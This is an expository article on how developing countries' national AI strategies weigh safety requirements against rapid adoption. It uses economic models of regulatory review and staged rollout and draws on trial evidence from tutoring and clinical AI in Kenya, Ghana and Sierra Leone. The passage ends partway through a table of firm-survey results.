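# Rapid AI Adoption and Safety Requirements in the National Strategies of Developing Countries

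## National AI strategies and the safety obligations they consider

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government sets out what it wants from artificial intelligence and how it means to get it: which sectors come first, what the state will spend on networks, data and training, and what rules it expects to write. By the count in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), more than 80 countries had published one by June 2026. More than half of high-income countries had a strategy. Of the 25 countries that the Bank classed as low-income, only Rwanda did. (Ethiopia has one too, but the Bank had not assigned it an income group.)

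The shortages that AI might relieve are worst in lower-income economies, those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income. Sub-Saharan Africa had 2.9 physicians for every 10,000 people in 2019, against a world average of 16.7. Governments there and in South Asia want AI in clinics, schools, farms and offices soon, and many are drafting safety rules for it at the same time. Economists, regulators and policy institutes disagree about whether such rules slow useful adoption, speed it up, or have little effect on its pace.

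### What the strategies aim at

*Charting the AI Landscape* (Radu, 2026) compares the national AI strategies of 25 countries on eight dimensions, including public-sector adoption, ethics, regulation, funding and skills. Governments across the sample put innovation first and see promoting it as the state's role. A few want to lead in setting technical standards, while most defer to existing international ones. Poorer countries emphasize using AI to expand public services and raise productivity.

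Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, launched its AI strategy in March 2025. It was the 16th in Africa, according to *The Kenya National AI Strategy 2025-2030* by CIPIT, a technology-law centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025) aims to make the country a regional leader in AI research and commercial use, and eventually a net exporter of AI. The priority sectors are agriculture, security, healthcare, education and public services. The government also plans three large data centres within five years and wants to explore making AI hardware in Kenya. The strategy would cost at least 152 billion shillings (about $1.2 billion) by 2030, half of it for infrastructure, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office*.

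Kenya's planners intended to address AI safety in stages. CIPIT's *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence* lists these as a national policy, non-binding rules, supervised trials to learn from, and then an Act of Parliament "as AI matures". Legislation has moved ahead of this sequence. The national policy was still a draft when the Cabinet set up a standing committee on 30 June 2026 to coordinate the ministries on AI, but a senator's AI Bill had already reached its second reading stage, according to Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026).

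Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI policy in April 2023, and the government is adding AI-awareness lessons to secondary schools. Nigeria published a draft strategy in August 2024. Its regulators rely on existing laws, though by mid-2026 the country was also debating a general AI law. India's strategy dates from 2018, when the government think tank NITI Aayog named healthcare, agriculture and education among its priorities under the slogan "AI for All". The government has since begun offering start-ups and researchers discounted computing power. The Tony Blair Institute's *How Leaders in the Global South Can Devise AI Regulation* (2025) recounts how India's technology ministry also introduced a strict safety rule, telling companies to seek approval before launching new AI tools, then dropped it after industry objected.

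The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, which its member states endorsed in July 2024, is not binding. On governance, one of the strategy's 15 areas of action, the Union urges governments to amend existing laws, such as those on data protection and intellectual property, and to write national rules in proportion to risk. The Tony Blair Institute notes that the Union also recommends ethical impact assessments and supervised trials. South Africa, an upper-middle-income country, withdrew its draft national AI policy in April 2026.

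### What a safety requirement demands, and of whom

A safety requirement is a legal duty meant to prevent harm from AI. The main kinds are easiest to tell apart in a single setting, such as a rural clinic that wants a chatbot to help nurses decide which patients need a doctor.

| Requirement | What the law demands | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | A regulator must clear the product before anyone uses it | The health regulator licenses the chatbot first |
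| Impact assessment | Someone must work out in advance whom the system could harm, and how | The clinic identifies patients whom the chatbot may misjudge, such as speakers of a minority language |
| Testing | The system must reach a set standard of performance | The developer measures how often the chatbot misses serious illness |
| Human oversight | A person must be able to check and overrule the output | A nurse confirms or rejects each referral |
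| Disclosure | Users, regulators or the public must receive certain facts | Patients learn that software helped to produce the advice |
| Incident reporting | Serious failures must go to an authority, usually by a deadline | The clinic reports a missed case of meningitis |

A country can impose safety obligations without an AI law. In 2023, Senegal's data protection commission refused to let a company monitor its employees by facial recognition, in effect applying a prior-approval requirement under a privacy law. In August 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court set conditions for judges who use generative AI, including that they be transparent and preserve judicial independence. A horizontal AI law covers AI in all sectors. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, and the World Bank counts six economies outside the Union that have since passed such a law.

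Suppose now that a start-up in Nairobi built the clinic's chatbot on top of a model from an American company. A provider is the company that develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, so the American company is the provider of the model and the start-up is the provider of the chatbot. The clinic is the deployer: it uses the system in its own work. All the Kenyan parties, and Kenya itself, are importers in the broad sense that they rely on a model built and run abroad. (The EU's Act uses "importer" more narrowly, for a firm in the Union that puts a foreign company's branded system on the market there.)

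Model-level obligations fall on whoever builds the model. A law might require the American company to test the model for dangerous abilities, document its training data, or report serious incidents wherever they occur. Use-level obligations fall on whoever uses the model for a particular purpose, in this case the clinic and, in part, the start-up. They would have to assess the effect on patients, keep a nurse in charge, and tell people they are dealing with AI. One bill can contain both kinds of obligation. Kenya's would apply to providers, deployers and users, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026 No 4*. The distinction matters in practice for an importing country because its inspectors can visit the clinic, while the model's developers work under another government's laws.

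Much of the cost of compliance may be fixed, meaning that it does not grow with the number of users. If a safety file costs $100,000 to prepare, a seller must recover $1,000 per clinic if it serves 100 clinics, but only $10 per clinic if it serves 10,000. Pass-through is the share of a compliance cost that buyers pay through higher prices. If a rule costs a seller $1 per user and the seller raises its price by 60 cents, pass-through is 60 percent.

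Regulators can reduce the regulatory burden in several ways. A regulatory sandbox lets a firm test its product for a limited time, under supervision and with relaxed or clarified rules. A letter of no objection is a regulator's written statement that a new service may start, on stated conditions, before a law for it exists. Under reliance, a regulator uses an assessment by another country's regulator instead of repeating the work, as is common with medicines.

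### Why the most capable models come from abroad

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, build them, and the most obvious reason is cost. The World Bank reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle are projected to spend $775 billion on capital investment in 2026, more than the annual output of either Bangladesh ($458 billion) or Pakistan ($408 billion). The industry also stays concentrated because engineers go where the leading firms are, investors follow the engineers, and new firms start in the same places.

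The Government of Kenya acknowledges that the country relies heavily on foreign data centres to store and process its data, and that export controls, high prices and supply shortages could keep advanced chips out of reach. It regards this dependence as a danger to privacy and national security as well as a cost.

Some AI models come from companies in developing countries, such as India's Sarvam AI and the African company Lelapa AI, which built InkubaLM for five African languages. These models were made to serve languages that large models handle badly, and they do not compete with the most capable systems.

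A country's control over imported AI depends partly on how its firms run the models. If a firm sends each question over the internet to a model that its provider runs, the provider can change the price, the terms or the model itself. The firm can instead download an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama or Alibaba's Qwen, whose internal numerical values the developer has published, and run it on its own machines. The developer's later decisions don't change the downloaded copy, but running it for millions of people still takes chips and cloud services that foreign companies largely control. The World Bank also warns that the share of notable new models released openly has been falling since 2020.

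### Adopt, adapt, advance

The World Bank divides a country's AI options into three steps, each more expensive than the last. Adopting means using existing AI tools without modification, adapting means fitting them to local languages, data and ways of working, and advancing means building frontier models and the infrastructure behind them. The Bank advises nearly all developing countries to start with adoption, put most of their effort into adaptation, and leave building frontier models for later, if ever.

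Two cases explain the emphasis on adapting AI to local conditions. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended more laboratory tests than was justified there. In Ghana, designers built the mathematics tutor Rori for basic phones and weak networks from the start, and pupils gained nearly a full year of learning over eight months at a cost of about five dollars each.

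The Bank describes governments as enablers that supply power, connectivity and skills, as users that buy AI for public services, and as regulators. It recommends that they start regulating with voluntary industry standards and existing laws, and write new rules where those leave gaps. How far they should go depends more on a country's capacity to regulate than on whether it intends to adopt, adapt or advance AI.

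### Three views of what rules do to adoption

The three positions below compete, though an institution can lean towards more than one. The World Bank's report contains support for all three.

Some argue that safety rules slow AI adoption and that poor countries cannot accept the delay. In the foreword to the World Bank's report, its chief economist, Indermit Gill, recalls that Britain was about four times richer per person than India at the start of the Industrial Revolution and ten times richer by the end of the 20th century. He warns that the consequences of "defensiveness or passivity" are too severe to bear again. Gill still accepts safeguards, and would have industry debate and develop voluntary standards. Others criticize regulation more directly. Vellum's *Examining Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* reports that when Kenya launched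 its strategy, some technology policy specialists there called it premature and too close to the European model. Delay can also cause harm that goes unrecorded. AI-assisted imaging in Bangladesh raised the number of patients screened each day for a diabetic eye disease by about 40 percent, and a rule that held back such a tool for a year would leave some people unscreened without anyone counting them. This argument holds only if the tool works where it is introduced and the rule is what prevents its use.

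In *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025) argue that good rules make adoption possible. (The "Global Majority" is roughly the developing world.) They reason that people take up a technology when they expect it to work without hurting them, that investors prefer predictable rules, and that machines designed for other conditions fail expensively. The Bataan nuclear plant in the Philippines, for example, cost over $2 billion and never produced power. The Tony Blair Institute, which advises governments, also says that regulation and innovation "go hand in hand", because businesses need some legal certainty and because careless systems cause harm that puts people off. The World Bank's chapter on regulation takes the same position. These arguments depend on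 the rules being good, since a safeguard that exists only on paper gives a wary patient or investor little to rely on.

The remaining possibility is that rules matter little either way, because shortages of power, skills, data and money limit AI use first. Gaurav Nayyar, who directed the World Bank's report, comes closest to this view in the World Bank (2026) press release, where he says countries must now build "power, connectivity, skills, and institutions". Nearly a third of rural schools in Sub-Saharan Africa have no reliable electricity, and changing an AI law will not let them run a tutoring program. Firms in the developing countries that the Bank surveyed most often named lack of knowledge and expense as their reasons for not using AI. But Nayyar's list includes institutions, and a competent regulator is one, so he may still think rules matter. A licensing delay that does no harm while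 a clinic has no internet connection also starts to do harm once the clinic is connected.

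## How a safety rule changes the decision to adopt

A rule on AI slows or speeds adoption by changing what individual clinics, schools and firms decide to do. A short condition describes that decision. A user adopts a tool when

*expected benefit − expected harm to the user > price + compliance cost*

Expected harm is the chance, as the user judges it, that something will go wrong, multiplied by the damage it would do to the user. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) start from the condition that a household buys an AI product if its usefulness minus the expected harm to the household at least equals the price. A clinic's calculation also includes compliance costs, because clinics have their own legal duties as deployers.

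Suppose the rural clinic's triage chatbot is worth $1,000 a year in nursing time and costs $600. A serious mistake would cost the clinic $3,000, and the staff estimate a 10 percent chance of one, so the expected harm is $300.

| Situation | Benefit | Expected harm | Price plus compliance | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $1,000 | $300 | $600 | $100 |
| A rule that only adds $150 of paperwork | $1,000 | $300 | $750 | −$50 |
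| The same paperwork, with testing that cuts the chance of a mistake to 2 percent | $1,000 | $60 | $750 | $190 |
| No rule, and warier staff who put the chance at 20 percent | $1,000 | $600 | $600 | −$200 |
| The warier staff, after seeing a test result of 2 percent that they trust | $1,000 | $60 | $750 | $190 |

The clinic adopts wherever the surplus is positive. In the last row, the rule may have changed only the staff's opinion of the chatbot and not its safety. Confidence can also fall. If an accurate test showed that the chance of a mistake was 20 percent, a clinic that had believed it was 10 percent would drop the chatbot and be better off, so a fall in the number of users is not always a bad result of regulation.

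A rule that delays a product removes its whole benefit until approval, regardless of the values in the other columns. A rule on the provider affects the clinic mostly through the price, depending on how much of the cost the provider passes on, unless the provider decides to stay out of the country. A rule that only raises the cost changes the decision only for users close to breaking even. An extra $150 will not change the decision of a city hospital with a surplus of $5,000, or of a clinic without electricity, which gets no benefit from the chatbot.

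The condition leaves out harm to other people. Guerreiro and colleagues distinguish harm to the user, which a household can avoid by not buying, from harm caused by other people's use, such as fraud or political polarization, which it cannot avoid. They also consider users who overlook harm to themselves. Sellers and deployers can overlook harm too. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models how much firms choose to spend on checking their AI agents, and finds that they spend the least feasible amount when nobody makes them pay for failures. A government can therefore have good reason to step in even if every clinic correctly judges whether adoption is in its own interest.

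### When review is worth the wait

A government adds up costs and benefits for everyone, including people who never chose the tool. Review before use is worth having when

*(fall in the probability of harm) × (size of the harm) > (yearly benefit) × (years of delay) + (cost of review)*

The left side is the harm the review prevents on average. The right side is what people go without while they wait, plus what the regulator and the applicant spend on the review.

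Suppose that the chatbot would bring a country $2 million of benefits a year, that a review takes one year and costs $0.1 million, and that a serious failure would do $30 million of damage. The lost year of benefits and the review together cost $2.1 million. That is 7 percent of $30 million, so the review breaks even if it cuts the chance of failure by 7 percentage points, for instance from 10 percent to 3 percent. If the review takes two months, the delay costs about $0.33 million, the total falls to about $0.43 million, and the break-even point falls to about 1.4 percentage points.

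Nearly all the cost of the slow review comes from delay, at least when the benefit is real. If the regulator doubled its spending on staff to $0.2 million and this halved the wait to six months, the total cost would fall from $2.1 million to $1.2 million, and the review would then pay for itself at 4 points.

A review also cannot remove more risk than the tool had at the start. If the chance of failure is only 5 percent, a year-long review fails the test even if it catches every fault. How many faults it catches depends on the reviewers. Chowdhury and Das (2026), in *Developing countries are writing AI laws they cannot enforce*, argue that Bangladesh, Ghana, Rwanda and Indonesia lack the institutions to make their AI rules work. If one tool in ten is faulty and an understaffed agency catches one faulty tool in five, its review lowers the chance of harm by 2 percentage points, worth $0.6 million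 in the example. That would justify a two-month wait but not a year-long one, so a weak regulator has more reason than a strong one to review quickly.

The formula leaves out the chance that a review wrongly rejects a safe tool, in which case the country loses the benefits of every year it would have used the tool. If the chatbot would have served for five years after approval and the regulator wrongly rejects one safe tool in twenty, the expected loss is about $0.5 million. Including this loss roughly doubles the cost of the two-month review and raises its break-even point to about 3 points.

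The yearly benefit deserves as much scrutiny as the harm. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Risk of Standing Still* urges health officials to weigh the dangers of inaction alongside those of new technology, and the right side of the formula accounts for the dangers of inaction. The Institute, which campaigns for AI in health services, calls the evidence of clinical effectiveness substantial and growing. But the World Bank reports that only 0.2 percent of articles on AI in health care measure its effect on patients' health or on the quality or efficiency of care. If a ministry uses a vendor's estimate as the yearly benefit, almost any review will appear too slow under the formula.

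Poor infrastructure lowers both the cost of delay and the potential damage from a chatbot, so it doesn't make review more worthwhile. If only a fifth of clinics have a working connection, a year's delay costs $0.4 million instead of $2 million, and the chatbot can do about a fifth of the damage, or $6 million. The review itself still costs $0.1 million, so a year-long review now has to cut the risk by 8.3 percentage points to break even.

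### When harm cannot be undone

The $30 million in the example is the total damage over the chatbot's life if nobody stops it. If the damage builds up at $6 million a year for five years, but the ministry notices and switches the chatbot off after one year, the country loses $6 million. A year-long review would then have to cut the chance of failure by 35 percentage points to pay for itself, and a two-month review by about 7. Good monitoring and a working off switch can therefore provide much of the protection that a review would.

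Some uses have no off switch. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, where it may be impossible to remove chatbots even after it becomes clear that they harm learning. The authors, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask how fast a society should take up a technology that is productive, possibly dangerous and hard to abandon. In their model each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new one may bring a "disaster", meaning that it proves to have many harmful uses, and the damage is greater the more capable the technology has become. When the disaster comes, some sectors find that they cannot switch back. Nobody knows in advance whether it will come, but each quiet year makes it less likely. A sector should switch once

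*this year's gain in output > (yearly chance of disaster) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (value of what would then be lost)*

Acemoglu and Lensman put the chance that the technology is dangerous at 20 percent, and assume that a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. They also assume that half the sectors using the technology cannot abandon it, and that the damage is one to five times a sector's output. Under these assumptions, and with growth of 2 percent a year under the old technology, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows at 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it grows at 3.8 percent.

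In the model, faster improvement in a technology justifies slower adoption, because the possible damage grows along with capability. The model discounts the future at 4 percent a year, so damage growing at 3.8 percent a year loses little present value even when it is far off. By the model's figures, the expected loss from a year of early use in the most harmful sector is about 1.7 times the sector's annual output with slower growth, and about 10 times with faster growth. If the possible damage is smaller than the new technology's output, faster improvement instead justifies faster adoption.

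Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early, because each counts only the damage it suffers itself. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. A social media company could profit from disinformation that is disastrous for a democracy, so a sector that should adopt last may adopt first. Acemoglu and Lensman would tax each sector according to its danger. If that isn't possible, they would let low-harm sectors adopt freely and bar the most harmful ones until the risk looks small. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though it is closer to a temporary ban on the riskiest uses than to a supervised trial.

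Acemoglu and Lensman ask readers to treat their conclusions with caution, and the 40 to 60 years are not a timetable for a health ministry. Learning in their model is very slow. After 20 years without a disaster, the estimated chance of one has fallen only from 20 percent to about 8 percent. A ministry would learn much sooner that a triage chatbot misses meningitis, provided that someone checks what happened to the patients. Acemoglu and Lensman also note that faster adoption may be the right course if rules can prevent misuse.

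### Early use as a way of finding harm

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge about harm arrives with time, whether or not anyone uses the technology. The University of Toronto economist Joshua Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes that this knowledge comes from use, and gives nearly the opposite advice.

His argument uses two periods. Suppose a tool brings $1 million of benefit in each period and, if it is harmful, $3 million of damage. An official who thinks it 45 percent likely to be harmful expects to lose $0.35 million in the first period, because 45 percent of $3 million is $1.35 million. But full use in the first period reveals whether the tool is harmful. If it is, the official withdraws it. If it is safe, which is 55 percent likely, the country keeps it and gains another $1 million. If future gains count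 for nine-tenths as much as present ones, that prospect is worth about $0.5 million, more than the expected loss. Even an official who expects a first-period loss should therefore adopt the tool immediately, to learn whether it is harmful.

This depends on being able to withdraw the tool. Gans compares the advice for reversible and irreversible use under both ideas of how learning happens.

| How officials learn about harm | Adoption can be reversed | Adoption cannot be reversed |
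|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Optimists hold back; pessimists may adopt a little in order to learn |
| In laboratories, or with time | Learning makes no difference to speed | Optimists hold back; pessimists' choice does not change |

*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary by Economic Policy, the journal that published the paper, concludes that there is "no reason to delay" where only real-world use reveals harm. That fits the reversible column but is too strong for the other. Gans would still keep advance testing, which he thinks works for products that behave in the field much as they did in the laboratory, such as medicines and building materials, but works badly where people change their behaviour in response. Generative AI, for example, may weaken pupils' motivation at first and later give them a personal tutor, and a short test would detect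 only the first effect. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small experiments that expose harms early enough to limit them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) try to combine the two kinds of learning in *Technology Speed Limits*. They assume that some harms appear only as use grows and others only as time passes, and that nobody can reverse the growth. They also assume that the company gains more than society does if the technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails. Under these assumptions, when the regulator knows neither what the company has learned nor exactly what it wants, the best safeguard is a cap on how fast use may expand, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. A ministry might allow the chatbot in 20 clinics, then in 200 once the first records look sound. The scheme still works if a company expands more slowly than the cap allows. Koh and Sanguanmoo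 leave open where to set the cap and how to enforce it, both of which are hard for an agency with few inspectors.

Guerreiro and colleagues reach a similar policy in a different way. The regulator either permits full release or requires a test on a limited group, then uses the test results to approve or withdraw the product. In their model, small tests are better because each of the first few hundred users provides more information than each of the next few thousand. They add in a footnote that if a test has a fixed cost, some products will be neither tested nor released, which matters a good deal for small countries.

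In the chatbot example, with a 10 percent chance that the tool is faulty, the expected harm without review is $3 million. Suppose the ministry tries the chatbot in a tenth of the clinics for six months. Delaying the other clinics costs $0.9 million in lost benefit, and supervision costs $0.1 million. If the trial exposes a fault four times in five, and the damage in the trial clinics is at most a tenth of the national figure, expected harm falls to $0.84 million (8 percent of $3 million plus 2 percent of $30 million). The trial therefore saves $2.16 million for $1 million, while the understaffed agency's two-month paper review saved $0.6 million for $0.43 million. The trial does better because it finds more faults, and when it finds one, most of the country avoids the damage, even if that damage is permanent.

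*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of firms that can wait, run a pilot or commit, finds that learning on the job has little value when the lessons apply only to one fragile system. It favours pilots that leave the firm able to change AI models. This matters particularly to an importing country, because its foreign provider may replace the model soon after the trial ends. The study adds that firms lose more by waiting when they face competition, so a firm may commit early for reasons unrelated to learning.

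The main alternative to advance checks is liability, which lets companies release what they like and makes them pay for any damage. Gans, in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that liability outperforms advance restrictions in many scenarios. Guerreiro and colleagues agree only if companies and regulators hold the same beliefs about the danger, because an optimistic developer expects to pay little in damages and releases too much. Liability can also discourage useful products. Gans cites research in which patents on medical implants fell by 35 percent after courts seemed likely to extend liability. It also requires someone able to collect the money, and a district court in a poor country may have little power over a developer with no office or assets there.

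### Why a poor country's sum can come out differently

AI probably benefits each user more where professionals are scarce. The World Bank relies here on what development economists call "weak links", the idea that a technology helps most where it adds to whatever is in shortest supply. Training a doctor takes nearly a decade, and a decision to expand the workforce takes a generation to have its full effect. Patients who wait a year for a diagnostic tool may have no other help in the meantime. Total benefits may still be modest, because fewer jobs in poor countries involve tasks that AI can do. If use stays at present levels, the Bank expects a much smaller productivity gain there than in rich countries.

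AI errors may also do more harm in developing countries. Few workers there have social insurance, so a wrongly refused loan or a missed diagnosis can push a family into debt that a richer state would have prevented. A clinic with no doctor has nobody to catch a chatbot's mistake. Gans treats spending on social security, education and cyber-security as insurance that reduces the damage when a tool goes wrong, and a government that cannot afford this spending has more to gain from finding faults early.

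Larger benefits and larger harms move the break-even point in opposite directions. If each is doubled in the chatbot example, a review must reduce risk by the following amounts to break even.

| | One-year review | Two-month review |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7.0 points | 1.4 points |
| Yearly benefit of $4 million | 13.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Possible harm of $60 million | 3.5 points | 0.7 points |
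| Both | 6.8 points | 1.3 points |

Doubling both the benefits and the harms of AI tools hardly changes how strictly a country should review them. Poverty alone therefore does not determine whether a country's review should be more or less strict. The length of the review matters more than doubling either the benefits or the harms.

A poor government may also care more about the present than the 4 percent discount rate in Acemoglu and Lensman's example implies. With faster growth and their other numbers unchanged, raising the rate to 10 percent cuts the expected loss from early use in the most harmful sector from about 10 times annual output to about 0.4 times. Much of the case for waiting decades therefore depends on a low discount rate, which a finance minister who borrows at high interest would not accept. A government facing an election might discount the future even more steeply, with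 less justification.

AI tools can also harm people who did not choose to use them. The World Bank describes shortcomings in algorithms that use mobile phone data to identify poor households in Bangladesh for assistance. The agency running such a system saves money on surveys and may never hear from the families it missed. Under the adoption condition at the start of this section, this would count as a success because the agency, as the user, is satisfied. Because the government is itself the deployer, a review by the same ministry is unlikely to be enough.

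Importing AI lets a cautious government wait and learn about a tool's general faults from its use in richer countries, without suffering them itself, much as Acemoglu and Lensman assume. Waiting doesn't reveal faults that depend on local conditions. Use in American hospitals, for example, would not have shown that a medical tool orders too many laboratory tests in Nigeria. A ministry can rely on foreign use to reveal general faults and keep its own trials short and local, testing the languages, diseases and equipment that nobody abroad will have tried.

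## What limits AI adoption in lower-income economies

How much a country gives up by adopting a safety rule depends on how many clinics, schools and firms would use AI without it. The fullest data on firms come from a World Bank survey of about 3,800 firms across India, Jordan, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Thailand, with 392 US firms for comparison. All were formal businesses with at least five workers, in manufacturing, construction or services. None of the six developing countries is low-income, and Mexico and Thailand are upper-middle-income, so the results are a weak guide to the poorest countries.

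### Fast uptake, shallow use

In Kenya and Nigeria, fewer than 5 percent of surveyed firms reported that they had first used any AI technology by 2022, and about 40 percent by 2025, which is roughly the American rate. The sample included only 360 Kenyan firms, so the margin of error for Kenya is at least 5 points either way. The figures also count any firm that tried a chatbot once and gave it up, so they don't measure continued use.

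The gap with the United States reappears in what firms do with AI.

| Share of firms using the technology, 2026 | United States | Six developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots, firms with 5–19 workers | 24% | 17% |
| AI agents or automated processes, firms with 5–19 workers | 14% | 8% |
| Chatbots, firms with 20 or more workers | 51% | 27% |
| AI agents or automated processes, firms with 20 or more workers | 42% | 14% |

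Small firms in the six countries are not far behind American ones, partly because small American firms don't use much AI either. The gap in using any kind of AI is 9 percentage points among small firms and 24 among larger ones. It is wider for complex uses. The World Bank scored firms on whether they use agents, automation or robotics, whether they apply AI to advanced tasks such as coding or to several parts of the business, and whether they have customized it. On a scale where larger American firms score 100, the gap is 13 points for small firms and 48 for larger ones.

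Chatbot use can grow quickly while automation lags, because a chatbot runs on a phone and requires no change in how a firm works. In Nigeria, 21 percent of firms that still keep their books mainly by hand use some form of AI. Automating a process requires digital records and someone to redesign the work around it. Firms with above-average management practices were about 17 percentage points more likely to use AI than other firms, after controlling for country and industry.

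The survey also misses most workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries, where nearly 90 percent are in businesses with fewer than ten people and more than half work for themselves. To estimate use by individuals, the World Bank relies on web traffic to ChatGPT. By April 2025 nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries were using it. The share was 4.7 percent in the lower-middle-income group and only 0.7 percent in the poorest group. About half the people in lower-middle-income countries and a quarter of those in low-income countries were online in 2024, so roughly 2 percent and 0.2 percent of their whole populations were using ChatGPT. These estimates leave out other chatbots, count a person with two devices twice, and are already old for a technology spreading this fast. Differences in the jobs people do explain only a small part of the gap. Work suited to generative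 AI is about three times as common in high-income countries as in low-income ones, but internet users in high-income countries were 36 times as likely to use ChatGPT.

Access to capital alone evidently does not determine whether companies adopt AI. In June 2025 the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank Group's arm for private business, surveyed more than 2,200 companies that it or its funds had backed. About 40 percent reported some use of AI, according to the World Bank's *How AI travels*. That is not far above the rate among ordinary Kenyan firms.

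Governments in low-income countries buy little AI. The World Bank compiled a set of contracts for AI in government back offices. The 19 low-income countries in the set have 338 contracts, or about 18 each, compared with 11,156 for the 40 high-income countries, or about 280 each. These counts exclude the free tools that officials use on their own, so actual use is probably higher.

### What the tools are worth

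The World Bank expects that, at current rates of use, AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in rich countries as in developing ones, and attributes about two-thirds of the difference to lower adoption. In its most optimistic case, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 4.1 to 4.9 percent a year in developing economies and from 1.2 to 3.6 percent in rich ones. Such projections multiply gains on single tasks, most of them measured in rich countries, by the share of work that AI might affect. There are fewer trials in lower-income economies, but they measure actual effects on pupils, patients and businesses.

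The strongest result comes from Port Loko District, Sierra Leone, where Google and the education group Fab AI tested a tutoring mode of the Gemini chatbot with 1,763 pupils in 12 junior secondary schools. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly assigned half of the mathematics classes to use the tutor and the rest to ordinary lessons. They trained teachers for a day and asked them to use the tutor in half of each week's lessons for eight weeks. The technical report *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a gain of 0.26 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. The average pupil used the tutor for 15 hours, more than the 12 the researchers had requested.

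Google's *Empowering African students and teachers with AI* equates this gain of 0.26 standard deviations with 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress. The figure is large partly because pupils in these countries normally learn so little in a year. A World Bank estimate that researchers often use puts a school year at 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations of literacy, and dividing 0.26 by these figures gives Google's range. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that stronger students gained most. Google tested its own product, although it registered the design in advance. Some pupils were missing at the end, but the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials, lists the losses as unrelated to which classes had the tutor. Eight weeks is too short to tell whether the gains last or whether pupils come to depend on the tool.

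Rising Academies, a network of schools, ran a longer trial of Rori, the Ghanaian mathematics tutor. After eight months, pupils using Rori had improved by 5.13 points on a 35-question test, compared with 2.12 points for the others. The trial enrolled 637 pupils aged 8 to 14 but lost a quarter of them to irregular attendance, according to *Five recent AI tutoring studies*, so the result applies to the pupils who kept coming to school.

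The evidence from health care is less encouraging, and it comes largely from one company. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with three years of training see most patients. Its AI Consult tool uses an OpenAI model to check officers' notes and alert them to possible errors. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025) studied about 40,000 visits and found that officers with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Kenya's health ministry approved the study. The gains depended on active efforts to get officers to use the tool, and the study did not establish whether patients recovered better.

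*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly gave an AI tool to 52 officers at 16 Penda clinics, left 51 without it, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. The mix of the two groups varied by clinic, and after adjustment for this, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool. But the margin of error ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher, so the trial did not show a benefit. At best, the tool prevented 13 failures per 1,000 patients.

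Officers with the AI kept better records and chose more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 serious alerts and rated 92 percent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. But officers fully followed the advice in only about 20 percent of those cases and ignored it in 23 percent, and the panel thought most of their decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. The model cost four cents a patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents, but Agweyu and colleagues caution that the four cents does not cover the full cost of owning the system.

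The trial could understate or overstate the tool's benefit in a typical public clinic. Penda already audits its clinicians, so there was less to improve, but a public clinic may lack the electronic records the tool depends on. The 2025 model is also now well behind the best available. Serious outcomes are rare in primary care, so even an important benefit to one patient barely changes the average. Michigan Public (2026) describes a Penda officer who heard a whoosh in an infant's chest and, after the AI checked her work, referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. She believes she would otherwise have sent the child home. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital stays would take more than 100,000 patients.

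Few other health tools have been studied even this closely. By the World Bank's count, 0.2 percent of articles on health AI measure effects on patients or on care. The rest are a poor basis for policy because, as the Penda studies show, a tool can reduce measured errors without detectably improving patients' health.

A Kenyan trial gave small business owners an assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, that offered business advice over WhatsApp. Businesses that were already doing well improved and weaker ones did worse, a difference that an average can hide. The World Bank explains that weaker owners tended to follow generic advice even when it didn't suit them, whereas stronger owners kept asking until they got something they could use. Along with the Sierra Leone result, this suggests that the value of a tool depends heavily on the user's skills, and AI laws won't quickly change those skills.

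### What firms and governments blame

The World Bank surveyed firms and governments separately about what limits AI adoption. Interpreting the results requires knowing which answers respondents could choose.

| Who answered | Question | Most common answers | Could they blame regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms not using AI | Main reason for not using it (one answer) | Lack of knowledge; too expensive | Yes, "laws and regulations" |
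| Firms using AI | Main constraint on using more (one answer) | Lack of knowledge; too expensive | Yes, "laws and regulations" |
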